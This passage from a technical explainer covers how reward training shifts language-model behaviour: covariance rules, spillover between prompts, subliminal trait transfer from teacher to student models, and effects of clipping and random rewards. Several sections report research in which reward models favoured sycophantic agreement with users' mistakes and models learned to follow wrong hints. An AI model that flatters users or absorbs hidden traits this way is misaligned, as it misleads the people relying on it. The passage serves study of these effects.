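The tilt shares the freed probability among the other three in proportion. The gradient step gives all of it to the most likely response, and also moves some probability there from the two in the middle. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain a puzzle in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. When the pairs were written in advance, training made even the preferred responses less likely, along with every similar response the researchers tracked. They explain that the rejected responses were already unlikely, which makes the squeeze stronger. The problem is milder when training uses responses drawn from the model itself, because those are seldom so unlikely.

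This arithmetic treats a whole response as one choice with one score. A language model makes a softmax choice at every token, and the scores at different tokens depend on the same parameters. The π² formula therefore models one isolated choice. For anything longer, the values of k(y, y′) between different responses also matter.

### Spillover to other prompts

A behaviour on a prompt x′ outside the training set changes by η times the inner product of the behaviour's gradient at x′ and the reward's gradient on the training prompts.

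Suppose a behaviour occurs at a rate p of 0.5 on each of two prompts. On prompt 1, responses with the behaviour get one more unit of reward than responses without it, and prompt 2 is not in the training set. On each prompt, the gradient of the behaviour's log-odds has length 1, and the inner product of the two gradients is 0.6. The gradient of the rate is p(1 − p) = 0.25 times the gradient of the log-odds. A gradient step of size η therefore raises the rate by 0.25 × 0.25 × η = 0.0625η on prompt 1 and by 0.6 times as much, 0.0375η, on prompt 2. If the inner product were −0.6, the same training would make the behaviour rarer on prompt 2.

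A network's empirical neural tangent kernel for two inputs is the matrix of inner products between the gradients of its scores on one input and the gradients of its scores on the other. Ren and Sutherland use this kernel as one of three factors that describe how training on one example changes the network's log-probabilities on another input. The first factor gives the direction in which the example pushes the scores. The kernel determines how much of that push carries over to the other input, and the last factor converts the resulting change in scores into a change in log-probabilities.

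They illustrate this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network assigns a higher probability to "4" on other images of 4s, and also on images of 9s, which look similar. Its predictions for dissimilar digits hardly change. These effects accumulate over many steps, and the trained network gives noticeable probability to "9" when shown a 4. They hypothesise that the same process may contribute to some false statements by language models, because a phrase learned in the answer to one question becomes more likely in the answer to another.

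The influence between two responses is symmetric. If a small step that raises the log-probability of one response lowers that of another, an equal step on the second lowers the log-probability of the first by the same amount, because the inner product of their gradients doesn't depend on the order. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves this for individual tokens. The symmetry holds for log-probabilities after one plain gradient step, but the changes in the probabilities themselves can differ, since a rare response has less probability to lose.

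In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) applies the same decomposition to training with a reward. Training on a sampled token changes the network's outputs for other inputs in proportion to the reward of the response containing that token. Part of the kernel comes from the network's final layer, which takes a list of numbers representing the text so far, called features, and computes a score for every possible next token. That part depends only on how similar the features of two texts are. The average cosine similarity between the features of distinct samples was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

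If two texts have features with a positive inner product, then considering only the final layer, rewarding a token after the first text raises that token more than any other after the second, whatever the second text means. The effect of rewarding creature words in one setting could therefore spread to unrelated settings. Tomihari uses this result to explain why training with a reward makes models more confident and less varied. The sampled tokens are mostly ones the model already favoured, and rewarding them also raises them in nearly all other contexts. The remaining part of the kernel, which involves the earlier layers, can distinguish between contexts and may oppose this effect.

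Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, call the link between related prompts semantic coupling. They trained a simple classifier on inputs representing Persian cats, rewarding it for answering either "Cat" or "Persian". They never trained it on inputs representing Siamese cats, but it became less likely to label them "Siamese", and the decline was faster when the two inputs were more similar. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 across conditions. In a classifier this simple, the kernel between two inputs is their inner product, so the experiment confirms the mechanism in a case where it is almost bound to occur. It is weaker evidence about how far a change in behaviour spreads in a large language model.

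A kernel computed before training also becomes less accurate as the parameters move. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable, and they report checking this on the digit network and on language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning with a penalty on the distance from the original parameters is equivalent to learning with a fixed tangent kernel. This supports using the initial gradients for more than one step, as long as training keeps the parameters close to where they began.

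### Learning a trait from unrelated data

Spillover can carry a trait through data that has no apparent connection with it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a setup in which a "teacher" model is given a trait, such as a love of cats, and then responds to unrelated requests, like continuing sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those responses can acquire the trait. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They also proved a theorem about one small step, and the theorem follows from the inner-product rule.

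Suppose the teacher and student start from identical parameters. The teacher takes one small gradient step toward a reward, a∇m. The student then takes one small step that makes its outputs on some set of prompts more like the teacher's. Let D be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on those prompts with respect to the parameters. The teacher's step has changed its outputs by about aD∇m. If the student reduces half the squared difference between the two sets of outputs, its gradient step is

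ηDᵀ(aD∇m),

where Dᵀ is the transpose of D. Taking the inner product with ∇m gives the change in the student's mean reward:

ηa × ∇m · (DᵀD∇m) = ηa × |D∇m|².

Because a squared length can't be negative, imitating the teacher moves the student toward the teacher's reward whatever the prompts are about, unless the teacher's step left its outputs on those prompts unchanged to first order. The theorem also covers the cross-entropy loss normally used to train language models.

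The theorem's guarantee applies only to the objective that the teacher's step was improving. Suppose ∇m = (1, 1) and the prompts' outputs depend only on the first parameter. The teacher moves along (1, 1), but the student can copy only the first entry, so it moves along (1, 0). The student's reward rises, as the theorem requires. A second behaviour with gradient (−1, 2) increases in the teacher, because −1 + 2 is positive, but decreases in the student. Imitation can therefore pass on the trait that the teacher was trained for while reducing another that the teacher gained as a side effect.

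The proof requires the teacher and student to start from identical parameters, because otherwise the direction of the teacher's update has no particular meaning in the student. The experimental results mostly fit this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same one, though later work found transfer between different models when the requests covered a broad range of subjects. The theorem doesn't explain that transfer.

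The theorem also doesn't fully account for the original effect. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda (2026) studied two open models and found that a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal signals, mediates most of the effect. The teacher's instruction to like owls acts much like such a vector, and the student learns one that points in a similar direction. They also found that the effect appeared in language models only with an adaptive optimiser, such as Adam. The gradients contained a small, consistent component along the vector, but without adaptive scaling a few unusually large gradients dominated the update. The theorem describes a plain gradient step and fixes only the sign of the change, so a positive change can still be too small to notice.

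### Few samples and equal rewards

Training estimates the gradient from a few responses. In the London example, the covariance for agreement is 0.08, but the product it averages, (g − mean g)(r − mean r), has a standard deviation of 0.385. With eight responses, the standard error is about 0.14, which is larger than the covariance, so an estimate from one batch will often have the wrong sign. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the covariance takes about 370 responses. Training can succeed with smaller batches because errors from successive steps partly cancel, provided the policy doesn't change much over those steps.

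Chance differences in sampling don't always cancel out during training, because each step changes what the policy will sample next. Fan and colleagues' classifier earned the same reward for "Cat" and "Persian" on the Persian inputs, so exactly reweighting its outputs by reward would have kept the two labels in their original ratio. Over 500 training steps, the classifier instead settled on one label. Which one depended on chance, since the label that came up more often at first received more reinforcement. Larger batches delayed this but did not prevent it, and momentum and adaptive optimisers typically made it worse.

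To explain this, they derive the policy that a single batch pulls the network toward. If a response appears n times among N draws, its base probability is multiplied by exp(β × n × advantage / N), where the advantage is the response's reward minus the batch mean, divided by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 50% of the time, a different correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time, and four draws produce the common correct answer three times and the wrong answer once. With β = 1, the probability of the second correct answer falls from 0.20 to 0.17 because it was not drawn. An ideal tilt with exact advantages would raise it to 0.27.

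Fan and colleagues attribute the suppression to small batches, but their formula implies that it can persist in large ones. As N grows, n/N approaches the response's probability, so the exponent approaches β × probability × advantage, whereas the ideal tilt's exponent is β × advantage. Even with unlimited draws, a rare correct answer therefore gets a smaller boost than a common one and may become less likely relative to it. The extra factor of probability is the same π(y) that separates an ordinary gradient step from a tilt, which would also explain why larger batches only delayed the collapse.

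If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, that prompt contributes nothing to the reward gradient. Near this limit, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that

|∇m| ≤ 6 × length × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where the length is in tokens and γ is the largest rate at which the network's scores respond to its parameters. The mean reward doesn't appear in the bound. A prompt on which every response is equally bad gives as little gradient as one on which every response is equally good.

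A tilt has the same limitation, because a behaviour's covariance with the reward can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. But the developer can compensate by using a larger β for a prompt whose rewards vary little. Gradient training uses the same step size for every prompt in a batch. Razin and colleagues point out that Adam doesn't fix this, since it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, which prompts with more varied rewards still dominate. The model's behaviour on a prompt with no reward gradient may therefore change mainly because of updates driven by other prompts.

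The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, small models by current standards, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many prompts whose rewards were low and almost constant. On two of these, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, prompts whose rewards initially varied less tended to change less in mean reward during reward training. The correlations between initial standard deviation and change in mean reward were 0.48 and 0.46, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 when the models instead learned from written examples. A brief phase of imitation before reward training largely solved this problem. On some datasets, imitation on 1% of the prompts was enough for later reward training to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after imitation on all of them.

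Sampled attempts at a problem can all earn the same reward even when the policy's results vary. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts all fail with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%, so under GRPO the reward contributes no gradient on that problem in most batches.

### Clipping

PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on one batch of responses. To limit how far these steps move the network, both algorithms divide each token's current probability by its probability when the batch was drawn. If the response has a positive advantage, the token stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is commonly 0.2. If the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing once the ratio falls below 1 − ε.

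On the first step after drawing a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping doesn't affect the first-order prediction. On later steps, clipping removes some terms from the gradient. Lu and Jiang prove, for the natural gradient, that a behaviour predicted to rise will still rise if the removed part is small enough relative to the original inner product. This condition is most likely to fail when the inner product is close to zero or many tokens have moved past their clipping limits.

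They also compared training with and without clipping on mathematics problems, using rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. One objective got worse while another improved in 19 of 30 runs without clipping and 21 of 30 with it, almost always on the same models, so clipping was evidently not the main cause of the conflict between objectives. The comparison doesn't test the effect of clipping when the reward carries no information.

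### Rewards decided by chance

A random reward has zero covariance, on average, with every behaviour, and its expected gradient is zero, so neither the covariance rule nor the inner-product rule predicts a systematic change. Yet Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that GRPO with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models generally did not benefit in the same way.

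The Qwen model already often reasoned in code, without running it, and its answers were more often right when it did. Training raised the share of responses that used code from 65% to more than 90%, even with uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the rise to clipping, which can favour common tokens even when the rewards are random.

Suppose each token's advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of the token. While the ratio of a token's new probability to its earlier one stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the positive and negative pushes cancel on average. Above 1.2 only the negative pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the positive ones, so clipping tends to pull the token back toward its earlier probability. But a token that started at 0.9 can't pass its upper limit, which would be a probability of 1.08. It can fall below its lower limit of 0.72, so clipping can only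 push it up on net. A token that started at 0.05 passes its upper limit at 0.06, so clipping can start pushing it down after a rise of just one percentage point. Over many batches, this asymmetry can strengthen whatever the model already does most.

This explanation is compatible with the first-order rule, because the bias arises only over several steps on the same batch. Sampling noise can also change behaviour, since the random rewards in any single run will happen to favour some behaviours and later steps can reinforce them. But noise alone has no preferred direction to first order, so it should sometimes make the useful habit rarer and can't easily explain a consistent gain.

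*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) re-examined the results and questioned what the test scores measured. Given the first 60% of the text of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, which suggests that the problems had been in its training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, correct rewards produced steady improvement but random rewards did not. If the model had memorised many of the MATH-500 answers, training that merely made it more consistent could raise its score without improving its mathematics. That would also help explain why the gains did not carry over to other model families. This explanation is compatible with clipping, which could change the model's habits in a way that raises its score on problems whose answers it has memorised.

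## How well covariance predicts what trained language models do

A fair test of the covariance rule would measure a behaviour's covariance with the reward before any optimisation, record the predicted change, and then optimise the model. Experiments published in 2026 come close to this. The rule predicted the direction of change well under best-of-N selection. It was less reliable over hundreds of training steps, where some behaviours declined even though their measured covariance with the reward was positive.

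### Forecasting the direction of sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues used prompts from SycophancyEval, a public collection of factual questions with a user's doubt or mistake added. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges an answer the model has already given.

For each prompt, the team used three public reward models to score the 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses described earlier, which a model had been instructed to write. The reward models ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

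They then sorted the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model's ordinary responses, using the same reward model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had earned more reward and fell on the others. The sorting didn't depend on the responses that best-of-N chose between, so the sign of the gap was a real forecast of the direction in which sycophancy would change.

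The forecast could have failed because instructed responses from one model may differ from the ordinary responses of another, and because best-of-N depends on how responses rank, which can favour agreement even when agreeing responses have a lower mean reward. The published result is a trend for each group of prompts, though, so we can't tell from it how often the forecast was right for a single prompt.

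The experiment also doesn't test the size of the change. The covariance depends on both the gap in mean reward and the base rate. Sampling equal numbers of agreeing and correcting responses gives a good estimate of the gap but no information about the base rate.

Shapira and colleagues also compared the model they had used for best-of-N with a public checkpoint trained from it with PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the rule, because the checkpoint may have been trained on a different reward from the one used to sort the prompts. Agreement earned less reward on most prompts, but sycophancy could still rise overall because the average covariance depends on the size of each prompt's reward gap as well as its sign. A minority of prompts with large gaps can therefore outweigh the rest.

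### Accounting for a change after it happens

Soubki and colleagues tracked behaviours during training, and their estimates matched the measured changes much more closely than a forecast normally would. They used the selection term of the Price equation, the covariance of g with w, where w is a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. They sampled responses from the model before the update and computed the probability of the same responses under the updated model, so they could calculate w only once the update was complete. They call the method accounting and say it doesn't forecast the course of training.

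The London example shows why we can't learn about the reward from a close fit. Suppose a process unrelated to the reward doubles the probability of both agreeing responses and scales down the other two to compensate. Agreement rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The weight w is 2 for agreeing responses, so the mean of w × g is 0.6. Subtracting the product of the means, 1 × 0.3, gives a covariance of 0.3, which equals the observed rise. A close fit confirms only that the researchers sampled enough responses and computed the weights correctly.

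In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model, to answer arithmetic questions with four options. In most runs, every prompt included a user's hint, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates.

Each of 512 test questions had two versions, with a different wrong hint in each. The model's reliance on hints was measured as how often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint named that option, minus how often it chose the same option when the hint named the other wrong one. This difference is 1 for a model that always copies the hint and 0 for a model that ignores it.

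Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The difference stayed near zero for models trained on less reliable hints or none. The sum of the Price estimates over the 100 updates was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, averaged over three runs.

We can also make a rough forecast from the reward alone. Suppose the model either copies the hint, which is right with probability h, or gives its own answer, which is right with probability a. The mean reward is then h for copying and a for the model's own answers, a difference of h − a, so copying should become more common when hints are more reliable than the model. For a model that guesses among four options, a is 0.25.

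| Hints correct | Gap in mean reward for a guessing model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | Hint has almost no effect |
| 25% | 0 | Hint has almost no effect |
| 50% | 0.25 | Model follows almost every wrong hint |
| 75% | 0.50 | Model follows almost every wrong hint |
| 90% | 0.65 | Model follows almost every wrong hint |

Copying took over in the three conditions where the gap is positive. Any *a* between 0.25 and just under 0.5 would give the same split. This is an after-the-fact calculation with a simplified model, and *a* changes as the network learns arithmetic, but the calculation uses no information from the updated model.

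Applied separately to each test question, however, the covariance rule wrongly predicts that copying the hint becomes rarer. Every test hint is wrong, so copying it never earns a reward and has a negative covariance with correctness. The models copied more because copying was rewarded on training prompts with correct hints, and the network could not distinguish those prompts from the others without doing the arithmetic. The inner product of gradients describes this spillover between prompts. The Price estimate includes the spillover because it uses the probabilities that training produced.

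### Features inside the network

Soubki and colleagues also tracked signals inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, over 20 updates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal signals into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. The trait was a feature's highest activation in the response. They trained only the layers after the point of measurement, so the same text always had the same trait value and the transmission term of the Price equation was zero.

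Before training, the researchers ranked the features by their correlation with correct answers and kept the five most positive, the five most negative and five with almost no correlation. For the ten correlated features, the Price estimates of the change at each update had a correlation of 0.98 with changes measured on separate samples, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.02. As with the hints, these figures confirm that the Price estimates correctly account for the change at each update.

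Features with a positive initial correlation generally grew stronger during training, and those with a negative correlation grew weaker, so the initial ranking had some predictive value. Most of the change happened within about five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The five uncorrelated features stayed near their starting levels overall.

Correlation alone can't forecast the size of a change. In a related experiment, two features had almost the same initial correlation with reward, 0.27 and 0.26. After three updates, changes in which responses the model produced had raised the first feature by 0.11 and the second by 0.43. Some of this difference may come from scale, because a feature whose activation varies more has a larger covariance at the same correlation. Multiplying each correlation by the feature's standard deviation would have given a forecast of the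 changes' relative sizes, but the published comparison covers only their direction.

That related experiment trained every layer, so feature activations on a fixed text could also change. Feature 27505 had an initial correlation of 0.26 with reward, yet its average activation fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates in all three runs. Responses that activated it strongly became more common, which added about 0.10, but the same text activated it less, which subtracted about 0.15. The covariance rule predicts only the effect of changes in how often texts appear. For the five positively correlated features, the change in activation on the same text averaged 55% of the size of the total change, compared with 2% for the negatively correlated ones.

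The accounting was also harder in this experiment because it compared policies up to three updates apart instead of one. Over the first three updates, a few responses had most of the weight, and the effective sample size was 6 to 12 out of 512. Soubki and colleagues checked the result for feature 27505 by drawing new samples from both policies, which required no weights, and found the same opposing signs.

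### Declines despite positive covariance

Lu and Jiang tested longer training on an equally weighted sum of several rewards. They measured the covariance between each objective and the total reward during training, and compared it with performance on test prompts. Most of the rewards were simple rules. For example, "helpfulness" was a word count capped at 120 or 150 words, depending on the dataset, and conciseness rewarded responses shorter than the average so far in training.

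The paper's main example of a successful prediction is helpfulness on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of training prompts, by far the highest share among the objectives there, and it fell by 0.04. But the rule depends on the average covariance over prompts, which was about 0.0003, so taken literally it predicts a tiny rise. The 42% is also hard to interpret, because if the true covariance is close to zero, many estimates from small samples will be negative by chance. The fall was small, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs.

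Results for other objectives contradict the rule more clearly. The covariances below are averages over the whole of training.

| Dataset and objective | Mean covariance with total reward | Prompts with negative covariance | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.0144 | 0% | +0.77 |
| XSum, faithfulness | 0.0030 | 0.1% | +0.64 |
| MBPP, programs that pass | 0.0081 | 0% | −0.14 |
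| XSum, coverage | 0.0004 | 1.9% | −0.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −0.0001 | 28.6% | +0.33 |

On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 while the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, a summarisation dataset, coverage (how much of a reference summary's wording the model's summary includes) fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Very short summaries can score well on faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's summary comes from the reference, because they contain few words that could be absent from the reference.

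Lu and Jiang trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on three rewards together: accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.02 to a peak of 0.50, then fell to 0.36. Less than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance between accuracy and the total reward. When the model was trained on accuracy alone, it finished at 0.535, which was 0.059 below its peak. The drop with all three rewards was 0.141, so most of the decline came from adding clarity and conciseness.

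Lu and Jiang explain the mismatches by noting that the covariance rule describes a single update, so it can't predict where a long run will end. That is true, but it doesn't fully explain the mismatches. If an objective's covariance were positive at every update, the rule would predict a small rise each time, and so a rise over the whole run. Averaging the covariance over the run could hide a late period when it was negative, which would explain the mismatch for some objectives.

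The difference between a gradient step and a tilt could also be responsible. But Lu and Jiang measured the objectives' gradients on three models and found that the inner products between pairs were mostly zero or positive, so the inner-product rule for a plain gradient step would also have given little warning. Other possible causes are steps too large for a first-order estimate, sampling noise, rescaling by the optimiser, and differences between the training and test prompts. The experiments don't separate these causes.

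In some runs, improvement was faster when the covariance was larger. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps and then levelled off. Its covariance with the total averaged 0.057 during the rise and 0.009 afterwards. This fits the rule, but the fall in covariance was partly inevitable, because accuracy varies little when a model is nearly always right, and that keeps its covariance small.

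The same training also had different effects on different models. Both Qwen2.5 models at the 1.5-billion scale lost accuracy after an early peak under nearly every method of combining the rewards. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved on accuracy, clarity and conciseness under eight of the ten methods. To explain this, Lu and Jiang turn from single updates to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which for a total reward V with maximum V* is

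½ |∇V|² ≥ μ (V* − V).

If μ is positive, the gradient can't vanish while the total is still below its maximum, so training should not get stuck. The paper's lower bound on μ is larger when the model already gives the best response a high probability, which suggests that some models start from a better position. But an individual objective can decline during training even when the total reaches its maximum, so a positive μ can't replace a separate forecast for each behaviour.

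### Steering training by covariance

COVER, the controller that raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target, is another test of how useful measuring covariance is. On MATH-500 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, the covariance for accuracy normally stayed between 0.05 and 0.16.

| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness |
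|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

A target within the normal range made little difference. Targets of 0.20 and above reduced the drop, but the covariance never reached them, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. In those runs it acted much like a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule with the same increases might have worked as well and would be a useful comparison.

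On IFEval, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights equal to its own average weights over training. COVER scored higher on instruction following (0.714 against 0.676) but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764). Varying the weights during training therefore changed the balance between objectives, without a clear overall gain.

Results elsewhere were mixed. On MBPP, the pass rate fell by 0.090 with COVER instead of 0.141, while conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. On XSum, COVER increased the weight on coverage at every step, but coverage still fell to 0.053. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, only one of the tested targets both reliably reduced the drop in accuracy and ended above ordinary equal weighting.

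A low covariance can also mean that an objective has no room to improve. On the safety dataset, the model scored 0.999 for harmlessness before training. Its responses barely differed on this objective, so the covariance was close to zero. COVER raised the weight on harmlessness to nearly seven times its starting value, but the score stayed at 0.999. A controller that also measured the variance of each objective could distinguish this case from one where responses vary but the better ones don't get a higher total reward.

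### What OpenAI reported about deployed models

OpenAI's account of the goblin habit comes close to measuring covariance. It reports that the reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets. Like the 30–40% of prompts in the sycophancy study, this figure shows how often the reward gap was positive. Without the size of each gap and the habit's base rate, we can't use the rise in "goblin" to test the rule's prediction of how much the habit should grow.

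OpenAI ran the audit after the habit had become noticeable, so it was a diagnosis rather than a prediction. To predict the habit before training, a developer would have had to think of counting creature words or check a very large number of possible habits.

The company's account of GPT-4o's sycophancy doesn't report a covariance either, so we can't use it to confirm that the update turned the total covariance from negative to positive.

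Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. This might explain why thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would favour agreement more than other feedback does, since they come from users rating their own conversations. A developer could test this by asking independent people to rate the same responses and comparing the gap in mean reward between agreement and correction under each set of ratings.

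## Small changes to the training data

If the people who rate responses tend to favour agreement, a developer can correct the reward model by giving some of their comparisons more weight in its training data and others less. A covariance also predicts the effect of this change, but it is a covariance across possible networks instead of possible responses.

### Averaging over networks

For a network with parameters θ, write L(θ) for its average loss on the training data (a measure of how badly it predicts them) and φ(θ) for some property of the network, such as its error rate on a test. Training produces a single θ. Bayesian statistics works instead with a posterior, a probability distribution over all values of θ that favours those with a low loss:

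p(θ) = prior(θ) × exp(−cL(θ)) / normaliser.

The constant c determines how strongly the posterior favours a low loss. In papers on this subject, c appears as nβ, where n is the number of training examples. That β is unrelated to the tilt strength used here.

Suppose a developer replaces a small fraction h of the training data with data from another source. The loss becomes L(θ) + hΔL(θ), where ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the old data. The new posterior is

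p(θ) × exp(−chΔL(θ)) / new normaliser.

This is an exponential tilt of strength ch, with −ΔL in place of the reward. Differentiating the mean of φ therefore takes the same steps as for responses and gives

change in mean φ ≈ −ch × Cov(φ, ΔL).

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced this approach for neural networks and call −Cov(φ, ΔL) the susceptibility of φ.

For example, suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two reward models. One judges mostly by length and gets 60% of a set of hard comparisons wrong, while the other judges by content and gets 20% wrong. The new data raise the length-based model's loss by 0.4 and lower the content-based model's loss by 0.1. The covariance between error rate and change in loss is 0.05, so with c = 300, replacing 0.1% of the data lowers the estimated mean error rate from 40% to 38.5%, which matches the exact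 result. Replacing 1% lowers the estimate to 25%, but the exact figure is 27.3%.

Physicists call this kind of calculation linear response theory. The magnetisation of a material fluctuates even without an external field, and the size of those fluctuations determines how strongly the material responds to a weak field. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) derives the covariance formula for networks from the same principle, the fluctuation–dissipation theorem.

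| | Push toward a reward | Change in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance taken across | Responses to one prompt | Possible networks |
| Starting distribution | Base policy | Posterior |
| Property | g(y) | φ(θ) |
| Tilting factor | exp(βr(y)) | exp(−chΔL(θ)) |
| First-order change | β Cov(g, r) | −ch Cov(φ, ΔL) |

A single formula can contain both kinds of covariance. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, tilt the data distribution itself, multiplying the probability of each example x by exp(hψ(x)), where ψ might be the length of a text. For a given network, the loss then changes at a rate equal to the covariance between ψ and the loss across examples. Putting this rate in place of ΔL gives a susceptibility of

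−Cov over networks of (φ(θ), Cov over examples of (ψ(x), loss(x, θ))),

apart from a small error that shrinks as n grows.

They used a formula of the same form to choose training data for a network with 15 million parameters that learned to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. They calculated the susceptibility using only the squares that had to be occupied for the path to exist, and the result implied that sparser grids would teach this skill better. The network learned to produce connected paths faster when they retrained it on mostly sparse grids, and more slowly when they retrained it on mostly dense ones. Without the restriction, the susceptibility mainly showed how well the network matched the average density of its training data, so they needed to know which squares to examine to make a useful prediction.

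### Sampling networks near the trained one

Nobody can sample the full posterior of a large network, so Baker and colleagues replace the prior with a bell curve centred on the trained parameters. This adds a penalty of γ/2 times the squared distance from the trained values. They draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch, pulls the parameters back toward their trained values and adds random noise. They record φ and the losses at intervals, then compute the covariance from those records.

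To find the effect of a single training example, they use a new source consisting only of that example. The result is closely related to an influence function, a statistical tool that dates from the 1970s and estimates how a trained model would change if one example had slightly more weight. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, compare the two formulas:

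classical influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ,

Bayesian influence = −Cov(φ, ℓ).

Here ℓ is the example's loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes its curvature. Without H⁻¹, the classical formula would be the inner-product rule for a gradient step that lowers ℓ. The formula includes H⁻¹ because it predicts where training would end up, and parameters move further in directions where the loss is flatter.

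A network with one parameter shows why the formulas agree. Let the total loss be 2θ², with its minimum at zero and a curvature of 4, and let φ be 2θ and the example's loss be −θ near the minimum. The classical influence is −(2 × −1)/4 = 0.5. Giving the example extra weight δ changes the total loss to 2θ² − δθ, whose minimum is at θ = δ/4, so φ rises by 0.5δ, as the formula predicts. The posterior, proportional to exp(−2θ²), has a variance of 1/4. The covariance of 2θ and −θ is therefore −0.5, and the Bayesian influence, which is the negative of this covariance, is also 0.5. Kreer and colleagues prove that the classical formula is the leading term of the Bayesian one whenever H has an inverse.

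In large networks H usually has no inverse, because some changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged. The covariance still exists in these flat directions, but its size depends on the penalty. Where the loss is completely flat, the variance is 1/γ, and the researchers choose γ. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way yet to choose γ or c, but their estimates matched the best classical methods at predicting the results of retraining.

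In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet used c = 300 and γ = 50,000 for a reward model with 9 billion parameters. At these values, the penalty outweighs the data in every direction where the average loss has curvature below about 167. If it outweighed the data in all directions, the covariance would be, to leading order, the inner product of the two gradients divided by γ, and the method would reduce to the gradient-step rule. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether sampling adds much to that rule. In the grid experiment, Hitchcock and colleagues found that an inner product of gradients showed a partly similar pattern but indicated less clearly which data would help.

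### Working backwards from a wanted change

Developers usually know what change they want and need to find the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, do this by inverting the susceptibilities. They arrange them in a matrix χ with one row per property and one column per training example. Leaving out constant factors, a small change s in the weights of the examples changes the properties by χs. Given a target change t, they choose

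s = χ⁺t,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. If the target is achievable, this gives the s with the smallest sum of squares that achieves it to first order. Like the exponential tilt, it is the least change that meets a target, though with a different measure of size.

Suppose there are three examples and two properties, the losses on an easy test and a hard test.

| Example | Effect on easy loss | Effect on hard loss | s |
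|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 1/3 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1/3 |
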